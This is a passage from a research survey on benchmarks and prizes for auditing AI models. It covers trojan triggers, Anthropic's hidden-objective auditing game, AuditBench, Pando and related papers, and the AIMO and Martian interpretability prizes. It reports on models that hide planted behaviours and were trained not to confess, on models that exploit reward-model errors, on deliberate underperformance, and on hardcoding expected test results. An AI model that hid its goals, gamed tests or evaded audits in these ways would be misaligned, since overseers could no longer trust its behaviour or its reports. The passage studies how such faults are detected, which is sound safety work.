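Early work used trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network produce a particular wrong output when the input contains a certain trigger. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 benchmark with 12 trojans in one network that classifies photographs. Four triggers were patches pasted onto the photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Another four were changes to the photograph's style, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans. The last four were ordinary objects, which worked less reliably. For example, a fork in the photograph made the network label it "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

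The benchmark scored interpretability methods by how well they helped people identify the trigger. Each method produced images meant to reveal it, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The researchers tested nine methods separately and all nine together, and the best result was 49%. Unlike FIX, this benchmark tested whether people could use the explanations. But the task was much easier than an audit, because a real auditor has no list of options that includes the right answer.

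A competition built on this benchmark ran from September 2023 to March 2024, with $8,000 in prizes. The rules are on *Challenges and Prizes*, a web page from MIT's computer science laboratory. Half the money was for the method that beat the 49% record by the widest margin. Competitors submitted their code and ten images or captions for each trojan, and the organisers ran the test with 100 contractors. The other half was for finding the triggers of four additional trojans, at $1,000 each. Competitors knew which wrong answer each trojan produced and had one guess at each trigger.

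A team led by Jieun Yun set the new record. It trained an image generator to make patches that pushed the network towards the wrong answer. Five entries tried to find the secret triggers:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and others | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Nicolson | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Moore and others | Correct | "Basket" | Correct | Correct |
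| Tagade and Rumbelow | Correct | Correct | Correct | "Christmas tree" |
| Nguyen | Correct | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |

The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the faulty network with a sound one. Nicolson's method listed the concepts that affected the faulty network's answers more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet classifier's. Yun's team looked for differences between the predictions of faulty and sound networks. Having a sound network for comparison was a large advantage, because an auditor looking for a natural fault rarely has a sound version of the same model.

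Several methods helped people recognise the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues describe trojans as a "basic sanity check" for interpretability tools, because many faults in real networks won't resemble them.

### A blind audit by people

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model had learned of 52 fictional errors that reward models make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate, and it exploited them, for example by including chocolate in a sushi recipe.

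The three teams that succeeded found the small part of the training data that described the errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's training data may not contain a few documents that explain its fault.

The fastest team used SAEs to find those documents in 90 minutes of one researcher's work. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well. The SAEs did better at explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette, which was a harder question. Searching the training data for the recipe found only other recipes. But some SAE features that were active while the model wrote the recipe concerned the errors of reward models, and switching these features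 on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

A team that knows the answer can't play again, so a game like this is a slow way to compare tools.

### The 56 models of AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single faulty model with 56. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the context. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and responds normally to everyone else, and another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific laws.

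The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from documents that described the model as having it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, with either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave four training configurations for each of 14 behaviours, or 56 models in total. In a post from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confession, and on about 2% after the stronger method. For the conversation-trained models, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

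The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation. The researchers tested it with chat alone and with each of 12 additional tools, which makes 13 tool configurations:

| Kind of tool | Tools |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Writing the start of the model's answer (prefilling); making it write the user's next message (user sampling); making it continue plain text (text completion); reports from Petri, an automated auditor |
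| Scaffolded black-box | Prefilling, user sampling and text completion, with a second model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers |
| White-box | SAE features; the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words; activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations; steering towards honesty; steering towards confession |

The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then names up to ten behaviours that the model might have. A judge model compares these guesses with the planted behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any guess matches. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool configuration 16 times, for 11,648 runs.

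### What ten guesses allow

Ten guesses make success much easier. If each guess had an independent chance p of matching, then

P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If p were only 5%, the agent would succeed in 40% of runs. The real agent's success rate varied widely by behavior. With chat alone, it found a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17.

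Allowing ten guesses makes sense if someone will test each one, because one correct guess among ten is still useful. But the success rate doesn't measure how often an audit would reach the right conclusion. A run with one correct guess and nine false ones scores the same as a run whose only guess is correct. In the X-ray example, inspecting every classifier also found all the faults, but ten of the inspections were unnecessary.

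All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the score doesn't measure how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. Llama also had quirks before the researchers changed it, and an agent that reports one of these gets no credit, even though the quirk is real.

### Black-box tools came out ahead

In their March post, Sheshadri and colleagues gave a success rate of about 37% for the agent with chat alone and above 50% for the two best tools, both scaffolded. The current version of the paper has slightly different figures:

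| Configuration | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri reports | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top tool, scaffolded text completion, leads almost entirely because of its results on document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those with the stronger training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The document-trained models learned about their behaviour from plain text, so when made to continue plain text, they may simply reproduce the descriptions in their training documents. The answer was in the training data, as in Anthropic's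 game, but accidental faults wouldn't usually come with a written description.

The white-box tools had mixed results. On document-trained models with the weaker training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the weaker training, they changed it by less than one percentage point. On models with the stronger training, the agent did worse with white-box tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

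These gains and losses nearly cancel out, but much of the poor average comes from steering towards honesty. Together, the other four white-box tools scored about 3 points above chat alone. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, while SAEs and the logit lens added little.

Even when white-box tools helped, prompting usually did as well. In one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, which makes the model write the user's messages, the agent found that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test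 how the model treated people from different companies.

However, the tools weren't tested under equal conditions. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle results came from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the scaffolded tools generated new prompts using hints from the agent. A behaviour that appears only with Anthropic's staff may leave no trace in a model's activations on general prompts, so the white-box tools might have done better if the agent could have chosen their inputs. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models. All 12 had the weaker training against confession, so the tuning may have improved the results for models with that training.

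### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a judge model a description of the planted behaviour and each tool's output, and used it to rate whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools passed this test but didn't make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

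One cause is that agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some document-trained behaviours, but on those same behaviours the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it generates the varied prompts that the agent would otherwise have to think of.

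Noisy tools can also distract an agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's reports helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With the reports, agents found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the animal welfare behaviour in 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

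The remaining cause is that recognising an answer is easier than thinking of it. One planted behaviour was writing the expected test results into the code instead of solving the programming problem. The SAE output included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which looks like strong evidence to anyone who knows the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Agents had the same difficulty with black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, agents mistook this for flattery.

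A judge that already knows the fault can therefore overrate a tool. SAEBench and MIB score a method's output directly, so they can't reveal this problem. But AuditBench's scores partly reflect the skill of one small model, Haiku 4.5. A better agent might use evidence that Haiku 4.5 ignored, and the researchers expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

### Pando's verdict on gradients

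*Pando* leaves the agent far fewer choices. It uses 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each trained to follow a hidden rule for answering yes or no. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it. The rule uses one to four of these facts, so a model might say yes only to red cars built after 2015.

One third of the models also learned to explain their true rule, one third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to give explanations. The agent sees ten cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those cases. It then predicts the model's decisions on 90 new cases. Every tool works with the same inputs, which avoids the unequal conditions in AuditBench.

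The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

| Extra information for the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
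| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. In the other two groups, the gradient-based methods did about 3–5 percentage points better than no tool, and the other white-box methods did almost no better. A gradient measures how strongly the decision responds to small changes in each fact. Relevance patching refines this idea.

The gain in accuracy understates how well relevance patching identified the relevant facts. In the group without explanations, the agent's list of facts had an F1 of 78.4% with relevance patching and 61.6% without a tool. But to predict a decision, the agent also needs the exact thresholds, such as the cutoff for the year a car was built, and these are hard to infer from ten cases.

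An analysis of the car models suggests why the methods differed. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored and looked similar whatever rule the model had learned, so they revealed the subject of the model's input but not how it decided.

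Pando includes another baseline, which weakens the argument for white-box tools. A simple program searched for decision rules that fitted the ten cases and combined their predictions for each new case by voting. It used nothing from inside the model, yet it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about the same as the gradient method. The program was given the form of the rule, an advantage an auditor wouldn't have. But its success suggests that the ten cases already contained some of the information the gradients supplied, and that the agent had failed to extract it.

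AuditBench and Pando disagree less than their headline results suggest. AuditBench didn't test gradient-based methods, and neither benchmark found much benefit from SAEs or the logit lens. The tasks also favour different tools. Pando gives the agent a decision to explain and ten possible causes, which a gradient can rank. An agent in AuditBench has to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave before it could use a gradient to explain the behaviour.

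The amount of black-box evidence also affects how much a tool helps. In the groups with false or no explanations, relevance patching's lead over having no tool was about 10 points with three cases and shrank as the number of cases rose to ten. AuditBench's agent can ask the model many questions, which leaves less for a white-box tool to add.

Pando also tested whether a coding agent could improve on the existing methods. The agent tried 78 variants in about 25 hours, for around $600, but the best predicted decisions only 1–2 points better than relevance patching.

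### Later methods tested on AuditBench

Researchers have been quick to try new methods on AuditBench. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, that makes the model describe its own behaviour. They first planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, then trained the adapter to make each copy report what it had learned. They then attached the same adapter to AuditBench's models, which it had never been trained on.

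The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The comparison figures predate the current version of the AuditBench paper, in which scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's lead over black-box tools may be only about one point.

The adapter's reports also need checking. Two models from another auditing game were deliberately underperforming, and 33.0% of the adapter's answers about them correctly described this. But 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that weren't underperforming contained the same kind of claim. On a copy of the model from Anthropic's game, the adapter's answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, while the unmodified model's answers revealed two. The adapter's answers never identified the objective behind the behaviours, which was to please reward models.

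The adapter works best on changes to a known original model. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that were already in the model when they trained an adapter for it. The adapter reported them in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours were added later. An auditor looking for a fault that arose during a model's original training would face the harder case.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two methods that also compare a model with its original version. The first simplifies the change in the model's weights. It greatly improved on earlier results for document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for conversation-trained ones. Scaffolded text completion showed the same pattern. The second method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the differences between the two models' word choices, so that words the faulty model would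 normally suppress appear in its answers. It did about as well as the first method and can also work without the original model.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test a specific suspicion instead. They train a model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but allow only a small, random share of its adjustable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly sooner than one that doesn't. They measure

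recovered elicitability = behaviour score with limited training / behaviour score with full training

A model that scores 60 with limited training and 80 with full training has a value of 0.75. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviours. The seven come from a second set of AuditBench models, based on Qwen instead of Llama. Kane and colleagues selected models that showed their planted behaviour clearly compared with the original, so the method may work less well when the behaviour is weaker.

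### How planted faults differ from natural ones

A planted fault usually comes from brief training on one subject, which can leave an unusually clear trace in the activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it.

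The results differed greatly between training methods, and the differences varied by quirk and tool. The most realistic method added the quirk to the data for one of the model's original training stages, which often made the quirk harder to find than the usual short round of training did. Quirks that a model learned by imitating another model were generally much harder still to find. The models had only about 1 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones. But the results are a good reason to distrust any ranking of tools based on one way of planting faults. AuditBench's four configurations reduce this problem, although all of them plant the fault after the model's original training.

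Planting can also make a model unrealistically hard to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that 80 of Pando's models had lost some of their general ability. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and another model could often tell their written reasoning apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a less damaging method. The logit lens's ability to recover the rules improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in the quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that improvement. Damage to the models may therefore explain part of Pando's negative result for the logit lens.

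Narrow training may make the planted fault easier to find, while damage to the rest of the model may make it harder to find, and nobody can tell from a benchmark score which effect was larger. Wang and colleagues recommend testing a planted-fault model's general abilities and how natural its output is before using it to compare tools. They also planted more realistic faults, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, and again found that auditing results varied with how the models did on these checks.

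Researchers can also get ground truth without planting faults, by finding odd behaviour in ordinary models and identifying its causes by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused the error.

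The researchers used thousands of such investigations to build a test. An agent reads a conversation and predicts whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It can also use activation oracles, SAEs or natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's tools for describing activations in words. None of the three improved the agent's predictions on either of the two models tested. This held for agents based on models from three companies, and with prompts that the researchers had tried hard to improve.

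The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included this causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The agent had to guess the connection, and the tools misled it about as often as they helped.

This is evidence that success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones, but the comparison is imperfect because the task also changed. AuditBench's agent looks for an unknown behaviour, while this agent already knows the behaviour and has to predict what affects it. A tool could help an agent notice that something is wrong without helping it find the cause. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change the activations, such as steering, because using them could come close to running the experiment whose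 result the agent has to predict.

Limited-parameter finetuning has produced a positive result on natural faults. Other researchers had searched for prompts that make Qwen3.6 35B misbehave, and found some that led it to falsely claim it had run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the adjustable parameters change, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. An auditor could use this method without knowing which prompt triggers a behaviour, but would have to think of the behaviour first. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

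## The AIMO Interpretability Challenge and the Martian prize

A company choosing an AI model to tutor maths students may find two that solve the same hard problem, and want to know which would still solve it if the numbers or wording changed. One model may have worked out a general solution, while the other relied on a cue that a small change would remove. Nobody planted this fault, and it doesn't show in the answers because both are correct.

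The AIMO Interpretability Challenge is a contest based on the company's question. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a separate competition for AI systems that solve olympiad-level problems, and its 2026 round attracted more than 4,000 teams. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying some of the best systems from that round. Each test item consists of a problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem. Competitors submit a program that predicts whether the model will still solve the problem after the change. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, accepted the challenge in July as one of 16 competitions for its December meeting.

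### From an olympiad problem to a label

The organisers planned to use 180 problems from AIMO, the Japanese Mathematical Olympiad and a well-known American school competition. They promise that half have never appeared on the internet. Competitors get 150 for training, and the other 30 form a private test set.

Mathematicians turn each problem into a template by replacing its numbers with blanks and writing a short program that computes the answer. One published template concerns a triangle with three unspecified side lengths. The solver must express the length of a certain segment as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and answer with m + n. With sides BC = 9, CA = 10 and AB = 3, the program computes a length of 297/208, so the answer is 505.

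Even in this example, the answer key can be wrong, because the program looks only for fractions with a denominator below 1,000. If AB is 4 instead of 3, the sides still meet the template's stated constraints, but the exact length is 5589/2821. The program returns the wrong answer, and a model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. The organisers may well choose numbers that avoid this, but they would have to check each template for similar limits.

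By the time of the proposal, the organisers had tried seven types of change. Five affect only the surface of the problem, such as renaming variables, adding typing errors or inserting irrelevant information. The other two require a mathematician. One exploits unstated assumptions without changing the answer, and the other removes a premise so that the problem has no solution. None of the seven simply changes the numbers, although the templates make that easy. The organisers describe the list as open.

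The organisers label each item by running the model on the changed problems and counting its failures. The ground truth is therefore the model's later behaviour, as in *Pando*, not a known mechanism. This makes the labels easier to check, but it also means they don't quite match the contest's stated aim of separating robust reasoning from "spurious" reasoning. For example, a model may reason soundly on the original problem but fail a changed version that has no solution, because it learned in training to always give an answer.

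### How many failures make a model fragile

The proposal defines a robust answer in two conflicting ways. In its text, the task is to decide whether the model will be correct on all the variants, but its formula labels a model fragile only if it fails on a majority of them. A model that fails on 4 of 10 variants is therefore fragile according to the text but robust according to the formula.

The company would probably want to know about a tutor that fails 40% of the time. But if a model must solve every variant to count as robust, the label depends on how many variants the organisers generate. A model with a 5% chance of failing each variant independently has a 60% chance of solving all of 10 variants, but only a 0.6% chance of solving all of 100. The majority rule is more stable, but it labels some unreliable models robust. An earlier description on the website for the Fields Model Initiative's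 *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* is closer to the strict rule. It defines a robust model as one that passes every check and a spurious model as one that relies on at least one spurious pattern.

The organisers may avoid the conflict by leaving out unclear cases. They plan to drop an item if the model doesn't reliably solve the original problem, or if the changes don't make its answers consistently worse. They would probably exclude the model with 4 failures in 10.

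This gives cleaner labels, and no method could score well if half the labels were close to a coin toss. But the company can't leave out unclear cases, and it can't tell which cases are clear without running the variants itself. Suppose 40 out of 100 cases are clear, and a method is right on 90% of those and 55% of the rest. It would score 90% in the contest but be right only 69% of the time for the company.

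The proposal gives nine examples of changes that lowered a model's accuracy, but none shows a model that reliably solves a problem and then mostly fails on a solvable variant. In six of them, the model solved the original problem only 60% or 70% of the time, so it wasn't reliable to begin with. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% when the organisers rephrased the problem, but still solved it more often than not. In the remaining two, accuracy fell from 100% to 10%, but on problems with no solution. This suggests that clear cases may be hard to find, although the examples are only samples from an unfinished dataset, and the full collection may contain many.

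### The baselines

The organisers had tested two baselines on one model with 8 billion parameters. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the data into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part has been used for testing.

| Method | Accuracy | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | – |
| Probe on the activations at the last token of the input | 58.4% | ±7.5 |
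| Classifier using the model's confidence while it reasons | 69.2% | ±10.1 |

Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the model's internals contain a useful signal and that there is plenty of room for improvement. This is plausible for the confidence classifier, but the case for the probe is weaker. The proposal doesn't explain what the spread measures. If it is the variation between the ten parts, the probe's average is probably above chance, but if it is the margin of error on the average, the probe is barely distinguishable from guessing. The organisers also tried several kinds of classifier and reported only the best results, using the probe's best layer. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate performance.

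A third baseline, still to come at the time of the proposal, estimates how far the model relied on memorised training data.

A useful addition would be a baseline that ignores the problem. The organisers promise that the public validation data will cover every type of model in the test, so a competitor could count how often each model was robust there and always predict the more common label for that model. If half the models were robust on 80% of problems and the other half on 20%, this method would be right 80% of the time without examining any activations. It would not help a company that wants to know about a new model. The organisers plan to report results separately for each model, which should make this kind of success easier to notice.

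### What 30 problems can measure

With at least eight models and 30 test problems, the organisers expect about 240 test items. For a method with accuracy p on n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an accuracy of 69%, the margin of error on 240 items is about 6 percentage points. But the items aren't independent, because each problem appears in eight of them. If a problem is hard to disturb, most models may be robust on it, and a method that misjudges the problem could be wrong about all of them. If all eight results on each problem were always the same, there would effectively be only 30 items, and the margin would be about 17 points.

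The true figure is somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between results on the same problem, then

effective number of items = 240 / (1 + 7r)

A modest correlation of 0.2 reduces the effective number of items to 100 and widens the margin to about 9 points. Excluding unclear cases, or problems that a model didn't solve, would widen the margin further. Testing several types of change per problem would add items but no new problems.

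The organisers plan to calculate margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of test examples and measuring how much the score varies. If they draw single examples, the margins will be too narrow because the examples overlap. Drawing whole problems, with all the models' results on each, would account for this. The organisers also plan to compare the final methods item by item, which can detect smaller differences than comparing two separate scores because both methods face the same problems. This comparison also needs to account for the overlap.

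These margins matter when many entries are close together. If 20 methods all had a true accuracy of 69% and made independent errors on 240 independent items, the highest score would be about 75% on average, purely by chance. The public leaderboard makes the problem worse because the organisers plan to show results on the private test set in real time, so a competitor could submit several versions and keep whichever happened to do best on those 30 problems. The organisers will limit the number of submissions, but a second private set, like the one Netflix kept, would be a stronger safeguard.

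### Winning without looking inside

Although the contest is about interpretability, the rules allow competitors to use weights, activations, token probabilities or "any other black-box statistics". A competitor's program could therefore test the model directly by rewording the test problem in several ways, having the model solve each version, and predicting fragility if most of the answers changed.

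The program wouldn't need to solve the problem, because every item involves a model that got the original right, and most of the organisers' changes leave the answer the same. The program has no internet access, but it could include its own language model to do the rewording. It also has an hour per problem on a machine with eight large graphics processors, which should allow repeated attempts, at least with the smaller models.

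The published rules do not forbid this, but they bar competitors from using extra labelled data for the types of change in the final validation set, and the organisers could decide that answers generated during the test count as such data. The rules date from May 2026, and the organisers said they might update them.

A win by this method would be good news for the company choosing a tutor, which wants to know which model to trust. Running variants is close to how anyone would check. For interpretability researchers, it would be another win for black-box tools, as on AuditBench. Štefánik and colleagues assume that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough to judge its robustness, and say that disproving this would be valuable too. But their assumption doesn't cover the model's behaviour on variants, which a competitor would test.

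A white-box method could still be worth having if it used much less computing than running variants, or if it revealed weaknesses to changes nobody had thought to try. The contest rewards neither advantage, because the score doesn't depend on how much computing a method uses within the limit, and the program receives the type of change as part of its input. Including the direct approach among the official baselines would at least show how much a white-box method has to add.

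### Entries and results

No entries or results were public in early October 2026. The website gives 25 October as the submission deadline, but the proposal's schedule gives 1 October in one place and has the main phase running until 1 November in another. Both list a workshop on or around 11 December, where the organisers will discuss the results.

The organisers expect roughly 20 to 40 good entries, far more than the three teams that took part in MIB's shared task. They have removed some of the obstacles that competitors faced there. Teams can apply for up to 10,000 hours on high-end GPUs, start from working code, and choose a separate track for models below 10 billion parameters, where methods that need a lot of compute, such as SAEs, are more practical. The task is also easier to explain than a circuit. The prize money is a weaker attraction. A sponsor might provide $500 for the best method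 in each track, though this was unconfirmed when the organisers wrote the proposal, while AIMO's own prizes for solving the problems came to $2.2 million in 2026. If fewer than three teams enter, the organisers plan to implement more baselines themselves.

### Martian's open-ended prize

Martian, a company that develops interpretability methods, offered far more money in late 2025 but didn't set a task. Its $1 million prize is for interpretability research, with a focus on language models that write code. The prize can fund promising projects through grants or reward finished work, and applications closed at the start of February 2026. No awards had been made public by early October.

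In its description of the prize, Martian argues that a sceptic could reasonably complain that interpretability findings often don't generalise beyond the examples they came from, that engineers rarely rely on the field's tools, that its successes are narrow, and that its methods take too much effort to apply to the largest models. As evidence for the second complaint, the company cites the weak results of elaborate methods on steering and on detecting harmful intent. Martian has a commercial interest in the problems it wants others to solve, but its judgements largely agree with what benchmarks in this field have found.

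Martian chose code because a program has a precise meaning. Researchers can run it, inspect each intermediate step and test whether the result is correct, so they can ask exactly which algorithm a model is using. The company also calls writing code the largest industrial use of language models, and hopes success there would be hard to dismiss as a result on a toy problem.

Better benchmarks are first among the kinds of work Martian hopes to fund with its prize. It wants them to compare interpretability methods with simple alternatives such as prompting, probes and finetuning, and objects to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare new methods only with other weak interpretability methods. It also asks for regression tests, which most of the benchmarks so far have lacked. In software, a regression test checks that a repair hasn't broken anything that used to work. If a developer changes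 a model's activations to stop it from writing insecure code, for example, a regression test would check whether it still writes other code as well as before. AxBench's ratings for fluency and following instructions are a limited version of this.

Martian will judge applications by how much progress they could make on its four problems, but gives no formula for measuring that progress. Its standards are also hard to apply evenly. For benchmarks, it says interpretability succeeds only if it provides the tools that work best, "with no exceptions". But it also invites mathematical work on what makes an explanation correct, and ideas for how regulators could use interpretability. A mathematical definition can't be tested against prompting to see which works better, so the judges will need another way to decide whether a theorem deserves more money than a debugging tool.

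Fazl Barez, who co-wrote the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advises the AIMO challenge and is also Principal Scientist at Martian.

### What each kind of prize encourages

A fixed score makes it easier for outsiders to compete, as in the Netflix Prize. By March 2025, 616 teams had entered the first round of the K Prize, a contest for AI coding systems (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). Konwinski has promised $1 million to the first open-source system that scores above 90% on the contest's benchmark. He planned to collect the test problems only after submissions closed, so competitors couldn't train on them, as apparently happened with some SWE-bench Verified problems.

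Such a contest works best when the score measures something close to what people want. A system that solves new programming problems is useful whatever its design. A high score in the AIMO challenge is less informative, since a team could get one by reading a model's internals, by running variants or by learning which models usually fail. The ranking alone wouldn't distinguish these approaches, but the organisers could publish all three kinds of entry and compare them.

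Martian's prize can reward work that no existing score measures, such as a new benchmark or a proof that a popular method can't succeed. Researchers also have no single number to exploit. But they have to convince the judges, which may favour people with established reputations and attractive case studies. That would be inconsistent with Martian's criticism that the field relies on persuasive stories. Losing applicants also learn little about how close they came, and the winning projects are hard to rank against each other.

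A third organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to the ARC science questions in MIB), is running a contest that tries to combine the two forms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Competitors receive a small neural network with random weights and must estimate its average output over random inputs, within a limit on computing. The smaller their squared error, the better they score.

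The black-box approach is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. Ten times as many runs cut the expected squared error to a tenth but take ten times the compute. A white-box method would calculate the average from the weights. ARC's white-box methods already do better than sampling on very wide networks, but break down as the number of layers grows. ARC allows both approaches because it wants whatever works best, though it strongly expects white-box methods to win. Its larger aim is to find out whether an advanced AI system would behave dangerously in a rare situation that testing on many inputs might miss.

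Some of the prizes depend only on the score. Others, worth $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second, go to the method that ARC thinks most improves understanding of the problem. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it is less interested in giving these to methods that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by a language model. A team can therefore win a prize for a better idea even if a more finely tuned entry scores slightly higher. ARC also warns that competitors could cheat its tool for counting computation, for instance by altering the count held in memory, so people need to inspect the entries even for the prizes that depend only on the score.

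The AIMO organisers plan a smaller version of this arrangement. They will require a short technical report from every ranked team, and they plan to invite some teams to present at the workshop because their methods offer broader lessons, even if they don't have the highest scores.
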